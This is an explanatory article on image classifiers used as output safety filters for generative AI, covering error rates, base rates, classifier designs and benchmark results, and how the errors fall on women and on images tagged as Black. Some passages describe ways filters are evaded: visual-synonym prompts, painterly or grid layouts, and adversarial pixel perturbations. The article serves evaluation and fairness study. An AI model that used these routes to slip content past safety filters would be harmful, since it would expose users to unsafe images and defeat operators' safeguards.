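# How Image Classifiers Err as Safety Filters for Generative AI, and Whose Images They Misjudge

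## What does an output filter do, and what two mistakes can it make?

An output filter is a classifier that checks a generated image or video before the user sees it. If it appears to break the operator's rules, such as those on nudity, gore or extremism, the system withholds it. The filter can mistakenly let an unsafe image through, which is a miss (a false negative), or stop a harmless one, which is a false block (a false positive).

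It is harder to establish whether these mistakes fall evenly on the people in the pictures, because the two kinds of evidence barely overlap. Researchers who compare women with men, or darker with lighter skin, have mostly run classifiers on ordinary photographs and counted false blocks. Companies mostly publish figures on generated images, with no breakdown by who appears in them. Figures from one kind of evidence therefore can't be substituted for figures from the other.

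### The path of a request

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a request to ChatGPT for a picture of someone enjoying a picnic in a park has to pass several checks. First, a language model compares the request with the company's policies and refuses if it finds a violation. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text together with any photograph the user has uploaded for editing, and it can also stop the request. If the request passes both checks, the image model draws the picnic. The output filter is the final check, in which the safety reasoning model examines the finished picture and the user gets either the picture or a refusal.

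Video gives the filter more to check. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company checked its video generator's output by running frames of the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene through its safety models. The company presented this output check as a backstop for cases where someone had got around the input check.

A positive result doesn't have to end in a refusal. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how an earlier image generator tried again instead. When the output classifier detected a "racy" picture (OpenAI's word for nudity or sexual content), the system sent the prompt back to the image model with a special flag, and the classifier steered the second attempt away from the content it had detected. In borderline cases, this could replace an unsuitable picture of a picnic with a tamer one.

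### Why check the picture as well as the prompt?

A prompt check can examine only the words and perhaps an uploaded photograph, and words are a poor predictor of what the image model will draw. Some users exploit this. Asking DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" could produce an image of blood when asking for blood would not, and OpenAI cited such "visual synonyms" as a reason for checking at more than one layer. The early version of DALL·E 3 also drew public figures whom the prompt had not named. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, in a test with 500 prompts aimed at public figures, the chat model rejected 33.8% and the image generation component, which included the output classifier, rejected another 29.0%.

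In other cases, nobody intends to make a suggestive picture, but an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced one from a benign prompt. OpenAI's examples include the picnic and a close-up of a woman called Sarah with her mouth wide open in shock. OpenAI saw the problem with people of every gender, but most often with women. By launch, it had cut the rate to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures.

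The tendency has persisted, and a common way of improving image quality makes it worse. Developers often use a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, generated images from plain prompts, such as one for a photo of a Black woman holding a cellphone, then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts to raise the reward model's score. They checked the results with an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, which looks mainly for nudity and sexual content. With a reward model called PickScore, the share of images flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. A classifier quicker to flag women would produce some of that gap by itself, but the proportion of the visible person that was bare skin also grew, 2.3 times as much for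 women as for men.

Two other studies support this, though their evidence is weaker. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for little more than a front photo of a woman or a man. Inspecting the images by eye, they found patterns of exposure that differed by gender, which they count among the ways the newer version had become narrower. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged images from negatively worded prompts to be more NSFW, whatever the gender of the person shown. None of these prompts contains anything that a prompt check should block.

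Prompts that look unsafe can also produce safe images. OpenAI first trained the DALL·E 3 filter on images labelled by whether their prompts looked unsafe, and found that this corrupted the training data because unsafe prompts could produce safe images. The same happens with the newer Images 2.5. Of the prompts that OpenAI designed to make it break its policies, 77.0% ended in a safe image from the larger of the two models tested. A system that judged only the prompts would have withheld those images unnecessarily.

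### Four outcomes for 10,000 images

Many classifiers give each picture a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks it. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, returns a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no flag (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A lower threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

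Suppose that 10,000 images reach a filter and 100 of them are unsafe. The base rate, meaning the share of all images reaching the filter that are unsafe, is then 1%. With invented but plausible numbers, the filter might sort them like this:

| | Unsafe images | Harmless images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 90 (caught) | 190 (false blocks) | 280 |
| Filter lets through | 10 (misses) | 9,710 | 9,720 |
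| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of the table:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless images that the filter blocks: 190 of 9,900, or 1.9%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsafe images that the filter misses: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. It always equals one minus the FNR.
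- Precision is the share of blocked images that really are unsafe: 90 of 280, or 32%.

When unsafe images are rare, a filter's accuracy mostly reflects how many of the images are harmless. The filter here sorts 9,800 of the 10,000 images correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate. Another filter that caught only 20 of the unsafe images and blocked 120 harmless ones would also be 98% accurate, even though it missed four unsafe images in five.

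Precision is the figure that tends to surprise people. This filter is wrong about fewer than one harmless image in fifty, and yet two out of three of its blocks are mistakes, simply because harmless images outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1. The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

With the same recall and FPR, precision drops to about 4.5% if the base rate falls to 0.1%, and climbs to about 98% if the base rate rises to 50%. Better prompt checks can therefore make an output filter look worse, because they remove unsafe requests earlier, which lowers the base rate at the last stage and makes false blocks a larger share of the remaining blocks. Precision measured on a test full of hostile prompts also does not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its test prompts for Images 2.5 do not reflect how often such prompts arise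 in real traffic.

Precision can also improve while recall stays the same. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool and still find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

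OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If nearly all of those are harmless, a filter with an FPR of 0.1% would wrongly block about 4 million harmless images a week.

### Who bears the mistakes

A miss harms whoever sees the picture. It may do more harm to the person in it, since a generator can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. With Sora 2, OpenAI set out to block videos of real people who had not opted in, and it added classifiers to detect non-consensual nudity in videos that did show real people.

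A false block first affects the user who asked for something harmless. One blocked picnic image hardly matters, but if false blocks fall more often on one kind of person, such people become harder to depict. OpenAI had a similar problem with the filters that cleaned its training data. Its filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of images of women. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broadest filters, which made the model less biased against generating women. Training-data filters and output filters work on different material, but both can make one group's images go missing.

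False blocks are also harder to notice. Someone who sees an unsafe video in an app can report it, but when the filter blocks a picture, the user never sees it and can't tell whether the filter was wrong.

"Error asymmetry" can therefore mean two things. The first is that the two mistakes differ in how often they happen and how much harm they do. Which mistake is more common depends on whether we compare rates or counts. In the invented batch, the FNR is five times the FPR, yet false blocks outnumber misses by 19 to 1. The harm from each mistake also depends on the setting. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds in Sora 2 to users it believed to be under 18, accepting more false blocks in exchange for fewer misses.

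In the other sense, a single kind of mistake affects some groups more than others. Detecting this requires splitting the table by group. If half of the 9,900 harmless images show women and half show men, and 150 of the 190 false blocks are images of women, the FPR is 3.0% for images of women and 0.8% for images of men. The overall FPR of 1.9% does not show this difference. The FNR must also be split by group, which requires enough unsafe images of each group, and researchers find unsafe images hard to collect and share.

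Child safety is one of the few areas where unequal misses have been measured. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that teams evaluating abuse-detection tools could not learn the false negative rate on AI-generated material, or how gender and skin tone affected it, and so set their thresholds incorrectly. That November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's performance and limits, for its own classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlighted its most troubling result, which was that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The false negative rate was therefore about 39% for images tagged as Black and 10% to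 16% for the other groups.

The result concerns a detector for child abuse images, not a generator's output filter. The tags are US racial categories, which do not measure skin tone, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the result can be extended to real cases only if the test set is realistic. Still, the result shows that a gap in misses can be large, which no study of false blocks alone could have shown.

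### When the rule is unequal

A filter can block one group's pictures at a higher rate without any classifier error. Suppose a policy forbids bare female chests but allows bare male ones, and a filter receives 100 beach pictures of topless women and 100 of topless men. It blocks all the pictures of women and none of the pictures of men. Measured against that policy, its FPR is zero for both groups. If the policy changed to allow both and the filter stayed the same, those 100 blocks would all be false, and the FPR for women would be 100%.

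An error rate measures how well a filter follows a rule, as the people who labelled the test images understood it. It doesn't measure whether the rule is fair. Anyone who objects to the blocks under the first policy disagrees with the policy itself, which a more accurate classifier would only enforce more thoroughly. A vague rule also makes the error rate vague. If a policy doesn't mention art, for example, nobody can say whether blocking a painted nude is a mistake. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) notes concerns about both error rates of NSFW classifiers, and also notes that different classifiers disagree on borderline cases.

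A third possible reason for a higher block rate for one group is that more of its pictures really do break the rule. OpenAI gave two explanations for why its training-data filters removed so many images of women: public image collections contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the classifier may have learned biases of its own. Only the second would be a filter error. Similarly, if a generator sexualises women more often than men when nobody has asked it to, even a flawless output filter will block more pictures of women. A user who asked for a picnic scene may then be refused because of the generator's error. Block rates alone cannot distinguish these cases; doing so requires labelling each picture under a stated policy.

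## How does a classifier decide that an image is unsafe?

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. An output filter turns those numbers, often millions of them, into a decision to block the image or allow it. Some early filters counted skin-coloured pixels. Modern ones use a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights on examples until the program gives the answers they want.

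Developers can specify those answers by labelling thousands of photographs, listing forbidden concepts or writing a policy. The choice affects which pictures the filter gets wrong.

### Networks trained on labelled photographs

The most direct method is to collect photographs, label each one and train a network to predict the labels. *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model* describes an open network trained this way, which sorts pictures into five classes: "neutral" pictures, harmless "drawings", "hentai" (pornographic drawings), "porn", and "sexy", which covers sexually explicit pictures that are not pornography. The network takes a picture shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the five scores add up to 1.

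A filter still has to turn the five scores into one decision. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), which compared how three classifiers treat different groups of people, counted a picture as NSFW if this network scored it above 0.7 on "porn". That rule ignores the other four scores. An explicit drawing that scores 0.95 on "hentai" has at most 0.05 left for "porn", so it passes. A photograph that scores 0.55 on "porn" and 0.40 on "sexy" also passes, although almost all of its score is in these two sexual classes. Applying the 0.7 threshold to the sum of the "porn" and "hentai" scores would catch the drawing but not the photograph.

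Other mistakes start with the labels. Laborde, who built the network, used scripts that collected pictures for the five categories from hundreds of Reddit forums. Labelling pictures by forum takes little work but is imprecise. A clothed portrait posted to a pornographic forum goes into the training set as "porn" unless someone removes it. Laborde planned a cleaning step, but it could easily miss some of these portraits. If most of those left in show women, the network can learn to treat a woman's face as a sign of pornography.

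The developers report 93% accuracy for sorting pictures into five classes, not for filtering them. Mistaking a harmless drawing for a neutral photograph, for example, counts as an error but would not change whether a filter blocks the image.

Labelled photographs can also be used to train a network to find body parts. The current version of notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, a free nudity detector, returns a label, a score and a box showing the location of each body part it finds. One sample output lists an exposed belly (score 0.80) and a female face (0.79). The 18 labels cover faces and various body parts, most of them in both "covered" and "exposed" versions.

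The detector's list of labeled boxes doesn't classify the image as safe or unsafe, so the operator must decide which labels matter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) counted only exposed genitalia and allowed otherwise provocative pictures. An operator who also counted exposed bellies would block many ordinary beach photographs with the same detector. The advantage of this method is that when someone complains about a blocked picture, the operator can look up which box caused the block.

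NudeNet has separate labels for female and male breasts, which lets an operator enforce a rule against bare female chests only. But the filter then depends on the detector getting the person's gender right. Labeling a topless man's chest as female causes a false block, and the opposite error causes a miss. The detector can also miss body parts that are small or hidden. By default it shrinks pictures to 320 by 320 pixels, which leaves very few pixels for a nude figure in the background. A sexual act in which bedclothes cover the relevant body parts may yield no detections that the filter treats as unsafe.

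Research results for "NudeNet" may refer to either this body-part detector or a classifier that notAI-tech also included in an older release, which gave the whole picture one "safe" and one "unsafe" score. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the classifier in its comparison of eight image safety classifiers, so the error rates it reports for NudeNet may not hold for the detector.

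### A small network on top of CLIP

Training a network from scratch takes many labelled pictures. Developers can save most of that effort by starting from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training moved each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so images and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For example, the embedding of a beach photograph is close to that of the words "a sunny beach" and far from that of "a tax form".

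LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of web images for AI training, built its NSFW detector this way. The detector takes a CLIP embedding and estimates a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW (Schuhmann, 2022, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*). Training on labelled examples changes only the small network on top of CLIP, often called a head.

The head really is small. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the documentation for a version of the detector, lists its layers: the 768 numbers of the embedding become 64, then 512, then 256 and finally a single number, z. This takes about 214,000 weights. In the storage sizes that Leu and colleagues list, the head accounts for less than one megabyte of the detector's 888, and CLIP takes up the rest. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

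score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the score is 0.5. The score exceeds 0.7, the threshold Leu and colleagues also used for this detector, when z is above about 0.85.

A head can learn from very few examples because CLIP has already learned to extract useful features from images. Qu and colleagues tested one classifier, MultiHeaded, which has five heads, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on just 800 images, all AI-generated.

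Because the head works only from the embedding, it can't recover a detail that CLIP has lost, such as a small hateful symbol in a tattoo. It can also pick up unwanted associations from CLIP. CLIP's developers had it sort pictures of people into categories that included crime-related ones and non-human animals, and found significant disparities by race and gender, according to a passage quoted in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. The test didn't involve nudity, so it doesn't show that an NSFW head would be biased, but it does show that the embeddings contain such associations.

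LAION's detector also has a problem with its labels. Leu and colleagues put its training set at about 242,000 images, and Schuhmann warns that the set is unsuitable for testing because people did not check all of the labels by hand. The training images come from the web, so using the detector on generated images creates a distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. Qu and colleagues found that the detector did worse on generated images than on real ones.

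### Similarity to fixed concepts

The safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, but it has no trained head. It compares the embedding of each finished picture with 17 stored vectors (lists of numbers of the same length), each representing an unwanted concept.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

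cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For example, if a picture's vector is (3, 4) and a concept's is (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the picture's vector to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions.

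This quantity is a similarity, so a higher value means that the picture is closer to the concept. Some descriptions of the checker mistakenly call it a distance, as does the name of the function that computes it.

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold. A copy of the code, Hugging Face's *IllusionDiffusion3 / safety_checker.py* (2023), shows that the checker subtracts the threshold from the similarity and flags the picture if the result is above zero for any concept. Three "special care" vectors also have their own thresholds. A match with one of these effectively lowers the thresholds for all 17 ordinary concepts by 0.01, but does not block the picture by itself.

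Here is how that might work for one picture and three of the concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Result | Result after a special-care match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.185 | 0.200 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| B | 0.194 | 0.198 | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.050 |

Without a special-care match, all three results are negative and the picture passes. With one, the result for concept B rises just above zero, which blocks the picture. The system then sets every pixel to zero, so the user gets a black image. Another copy of the code, Hugging Face's *test-model / safety_checker.py* (2023), adds a warning about potential NSFW content and advice to try a different prompt or seed (the number that sets the generator's initial random noise). The warning doesn't name the concept responsible.

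Users can't easily find out, either. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the contributor natolambert wrote that the concepts are "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, and that each one has a hand-engineered weight, which the code uses as its threshold. The model card has no information on how well those settings work. CompVis, the group that shared the checker, left "More information needed" under both training data and testing data.

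This design can cause false blocks in two ways. First, an image such as a marble nude or a medical diagram may be close in meaning to a nudity-related concept without being something the operator wants to block. Second, an image must stay under all 17 thresholds to pass, so each concept on the list adds another chance of a false block. Schramowski decided against using the checker to evaluate images because of its "high false positive rate", though he considered it suitable for warning users and hiding potentially inappropriate images. According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block harmless images.

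The checker misses unsafe images when its list leaves out what they show. Qu and colleagues sorted unsafe images into 11 categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, but scored the checker only on sexual content because they judged that it didn't cover the others.

### Q16 and its two learned prompts

Q16 is a CLIP-based classifier that covers a much broader range of inappropriate content. It is named after a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built it from two text prompts, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones.

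Qu and colleagues explain that Q16's developers began with sentences like "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and used CLIP to convert them into embeddings. They then adjusted the numbers in these two embeddings, step by step, so that labelled images were closer to the correct one. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to any readable sentence, but they work in the same way as a sentence's embedding would. To classify a new image, Q16 computes its cosine similarity to each embedding and picks the higher. An image with a similarity of 0.24 to the negative embedding and 0.22 to the positive one counts as inappropriate.

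Q16's training labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of photographs that people had rated for how morally good or bad the content seemed. The full training set had only 1,506 images. Q16's developers treated images with a moral score above 3.5 as positive and those below 2.5 as negative, and left out the rest. Q16 therefore learned from clear cases, without the borderline images that are hardest for a filter to classify.

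Moral negativity also fits badly with most content policies. It covers harm, inequality, degradation and deception, so a news photograph of a bombed street could count as inappropriate even though it breaks no rule. But Qu and colleagues concluded that Q16 doesn't cover sexual content, which is why researchers often run it alongside NudeNet.

### Models that take a written policy

Changing the definition of "unsafe" in any of these designs means finding new labels, concepts or thresholds. The change is quicker with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in words. The operator writes the policy in ordinary language, gives it to the model with the image, and asks whether the image breaks the policy.

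*ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes an open model built for this job. It has 4 billion weights, which is small for a VLM. Each prompt contains one policy, such as a ban on images showing "explicit or graphic sexual acts", so checking an image against three policies takes three prompts. The prompt also includes an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No".

The answer itself is only one word, but a language model produces words by giving each possible next word a probability, and ShieldGemma 2 uses these to compute a score:

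score = (Y + α) / (Y + N + 2α)

Y is the probability of "Yes" raised to the power 1/T, and N is the same for "No". The operator can choose T (the temperature) and α. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the rest spread over other words. If T is 1 and α is 0, the score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.59, and lowering T to 0.5 raises it to 0.80. Keeping T at 1 but setting α to 0.1 gives 0.64. With a threshold of 0.65, the operator's choice of T and α determines whether the system blocks this picture.

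The team used little human labelling. It generated about 10,000 images for each of its three policies (on sexual, dangerous and violent content), added 120,000 from the web, and had a larger Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, label them. ShieldGemma 2 therefore learned to reproduce Gemini's labels, presumably including some of the wrong ones. The team also added borderline images based on prompts that had fooled an earlier model.

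The team tested ShieldGemma 2 on roughly 500 generated images per policy, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard, an earlier open model of the same type. All three models in this table worked from Google's policies:

| Policy (precision / recall) | ShieldGemma 2 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88% / 90% | 68% / 98% | 67% / 99% |
| Dangerous | 96% / 92% | 84% / 99% | 82% / 90% |
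| Violent | 80% / 90% | 40% / 100% | 40% / 100% |

For violence, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violating image, but most of the images they flagged were harmless. ShieldGemma 2 missed about one violating image in ten, and about four in five of the images it flagged were violations. Its precision would be lower in normal use, because 32% of the test images broke the policy, a far higher share than a filter would normally meet. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 10%. If only 1% of images were violent, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 8%. The test also favoured ShieldGemma 2, Google's model, to some extent, since the images came from Google's own generation pipeline and the labels followed its policies. The team varied the gender and sexual orientation of the people in its generated images, but its main results are broken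 down by policy, not by group.

Another of the team's tests shows how much an error rate depends on whose policy the labels follow. The team took real and generated images from Qu and colleagues' collection and relabelled them under Google's policies, which changed many labels from "unsafe" to harmless. Against the new labels, LlavaGuard had an FPR of 87% for violence when it followed its original policy and 60% when it was given Google's, so a large part of its apparent error came from the difference between the policies. ShieldGemma 2's FPR was 4%.

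The wording of the prompt affects the results even when the policy stays the same. Qu and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is 1 for a perfect classifier. Asking for "safe" or "unsafe" gave 0.61. Adding a definition of unsafe content raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. They counted a VLM's refusal to answer as "unsafe", which is sensible for a filter but means that an overcautious model will block more images. At the time, checking 1,000 images with GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost around $20.

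Newer guard models differ in how far an operator can change the rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares models on social media posts. One of them, Llama Guard 4, always applies the list of harms it was trained on. Another, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, accepts a different policy each time and returns a score for each type of harm. By default, it labels a post safe if every score is below 0.5, and otherwise gives it the label with the highest score. ShieldGemma 2 also accepts any policy, but its developers trained it on only three.

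VLMs can also use context that a classifier working from the picture alone would miss. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a GPT model customised to look for deceptive content and third-party material in the company's first public video generator. The model received the prompt, any uploads and the output together, so it could detect harmful combinations of words and pictures. The safety reasoning model that checks finished pictures in ChatGPT can also handle text and images together. ShieldGemma 2, by contrast, takes one image at a time without the surrounding conversation, and its developers say it isn't designed for pictures that become harmful only through text written across them.

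### When is a score a probability?

A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the picture is unsafe only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 70% of all the pictures it scores at 0.7 really are unsafe. A classifier can produce scores between 0 and 1 without being calibrated.

The results from Stable Diffusion's checker are not probabilities. The code only subtracts thresholds from similarities, so a result of +0.006 does not measure how likely the picture is to be unsafe, although Natolambert's description mentions a "class probability". The sigmoid in LAION's detector always produces a number between 0 and 1, whether or not it is calibrated. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a guide to using that detector, calls the output a probability but also advises users to look at a sample of scores before setting a threshold, which is good advice for any of these classifiers.

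Even a calibrated score stops matching the true probability when the base rate, the share of images that are unsafe, changes. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the images are unsafe, a score of 0.7 there means odds of 7 to 3 that an image is unsafe. Where only 1% of images are unsafe, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If unsafe and harmless images otherwise look the same as before, the odds for an image scoring 0.7 are also 99 times lower, at about 0.024 to 1, which is a chance of about 2.3%. When the classifier is used on generated images, their appearance changes too, and no simple formula corrects for that.

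A filter that blocks pictures above a threshold can still work well with uncalibrated scores, as long as unsafe pictures score higher than harmless ones. But a threshold chosen for one classifier is no guide to the right threshold for another. Leu and colleagues used 0.7 for both the five-class network and LAION's detector, although the network's score is a share of a total divided among five classes and the detector's is the output of a sigmoid.

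### From pictures to video

Most of these classifiers take one still image at a time. To check a video, a system has to choose frames, score them and combine the results. OpenAI says that its child-safety checks on Sora in 2024 used output classifiers that scanned two frames per second, and that it blocked any video it judged unsafe. Sora's videos lasted up to 20 seconds, so the classifiers checked at most 40 frames, while a 20-second video at the common rate of 30 frames per second has 600.

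Anything that appears for less than half a second can fall between two checks. A nude figure visible for a fifth of a second has only a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Checking more frames reduces this risk but takes more computing time. The older release of NudeNet instead scored only the "unique" frames of a video, which saved computing time on long, still scenes but could skip a frame in which only a small detail had changed.

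More frames also mean more chances of a false block. Suppose a single flagged frame blocks a video, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames. If its mistakes were independent, it would block 3.9% of harmless 40-frame videos. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong, but still higher than for a single picture.

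Some harm in a video is not visible in any single frame. If someone speaks a threat over a quiet street scene, a filter that checks only frames will miss it, however many it samples. Sora 2's output check includes the audio transcript, so it might catch the threat.

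## How often do the classifiers miss unsafe images?

Measured miss rates range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the classifier, the kind of harm and who labelled the images. Much of this spread comes from how researchers choose and label their test images, so a miss rate means little without details of the test.

### A test of eight classifiers

UnsafeBench, a 2024 comparison of eight classifiers by Qu and colleagues, used images found by searching for 158 phrases that described unsafe content. The real-world images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and the generated ones came from Lexica, an online gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion output. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. After dropping 2,786 images that were too blurry or unclear to judge, the team had 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The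 classifiers and generators are now old, but the test still shows how hard it is to measure misses.

Most of the results are F1 scores. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter with a precision of 1 that catches only a tenth of the unsafe images (a recall of 0.1) has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the plain average of its precision and recall would be 0.55.

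The results on hateful images show what the score can hide. This part of the test had 160 hateful images and 830 harmless ones. Q16, the classifier with two learned prompts, and GPT-4V, the general-purpose vision-language model, made opposite mistakes. The counts here follow from the published rates:

| | Hateful images missed (FNR) | Harmless images blocked (FPR) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49 (30.6%) | 138 (16.6%) | 0.533 |
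| GPT-4V | 23 (14.4%) | 353 (42.5%) | 0.423 |

GPT-4V caught 137 hateful images but also blocked 353 harmless ones, so its precision was 28%. This low precision put its F1 score below Q16's, even though Q16 missed twice as many hateful images. An operator who cared mainly about misses would have been better off with GPT-4V, despite its lower F1. Both classifiers missed some well-known symbols, including a tattooed swastika and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme.

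F1 also depends on the base rate, so comparing categories by F1 is risky. Qu and colleagues found average scores close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm, and concluded that classifiers detect the first two more effectively. But 65% of the images in the sexual category were unsafe, compared with 16% in the hate category. A filter that blocked every picture would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, giving it an F1 of 0.79 for sexual images and 0.28 for hateful ones. Of the seven classifiers tested on sexual images, only GPT-4V, at 0.847, did better than that. The others were still more useful than blocking everything, since they let some harmless pictures through, but we can't conclude from their F1 scores that they recognised sexual images better than hateful ones.

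### From real images to generated ones

Most of these classifiers learned from real-world images, so generated ones present them with a distribution shift. Several had lower scores for sexual content on the generated images:

| F1 on sexual content | Real-world images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
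| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Blocking everything | 0.817 | 0.757 |

MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, instead did better on generated images than on real ones, as one would expect if training data were the cause. But training data can't be the whole cause, because LLaVA, an open vision-language model with no special training for this task, also did much better on generated images (0.866) than on real ones (0.674).

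The last row, calculated from the published image counts, may be another reason for caution. Unsafe pictures made up 69% of the real images in this category but only 61% of the generated ones. For a filter that blocks every image, that difference alone lowers F1 by 0.06, slightly more than NudeNet's whole decline. A more selective filter would lose less, so the larger falls for Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's detector are harder to explain this way.

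These scores don't give a miss rate, but they do set limits on it. If a test contains U unsafe images and the filter makes B false blocks, rearranging the formula gives:

recall = F1 × (1 + B/U) / (2 − F1)

The generated images in the sexual category included 331 unsafe and 213 harmless ones, so B must lie between 0 and 213. NudeNet therefore missed between 30% and 58% of the unsafe images, and Stable Diffusion's checker missed between 6% and 43%.

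Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity and found that many of the generated ones looked like paintings or drawings, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. To test the effect of both features, they took real sexual and violent images that NudeNet, LAION's detector or Q16 had classified correctly, and used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths. They also arranged the images in grids of two by two, three by three and four by four. After they removed cases in which the redrawing changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally got fewer right as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid larger.

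This is better evidence than the F1 scores because the content stays the same while the style or layout changes. But the test is small, and it began with images the classifiers had judged correctly, so their accuracy could only fall. Grids probably cause errors because classifiers shrink images before checking them, which leaves each tile in a four-by-four grid with only a sixteenth of the remaining pixels.

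Qu and colleagues labelled images by their content, regardless of style, but acknowledged that this choice was debatable. Under a policy that allowed nudity in art, some of the paintings counted as misses would have been classified correctly.

Deliberate attacks produced far more misses. The researchers made changes to images that were too small for a person to notice but were chosen to push a classifier towards the wrong answer. Under the strongest attack, the five conventional classifiers got almost none of the altered images right, though they had classified all of the originals correctly. LLaVA still got 59% to 71% right. These attacks require access to the classifier's weights, and someone using a hosted image generator can't alter the pixels before the output filter checks them. The attacks matter more where people run an open filter on images from elsewhere.

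### Training on generated images

As a remedy, Qu and colleagues proposed training on both kinds of image. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their dataset and called the result PerspectiveVision. A user can choose which of the 11 categories count as unsafe, and the model replies with a verdict and the category. To teach it to follow the user's choice, they also trained it on unsafe images paired with lists of categories that left out the relevant one, and labeled these examples "safe".

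On the remaining 20% of the dataset, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844 and GPT-4V 0.717. That comparison favours PerspectiveVision, which was trained on labels from the same three people. On a fairer test of 800 generated images from other sources, none used in training, PerspectiveVision still had a clear lead, with 0.675 to GPT-4V's 0.577, but both scores were much lower.

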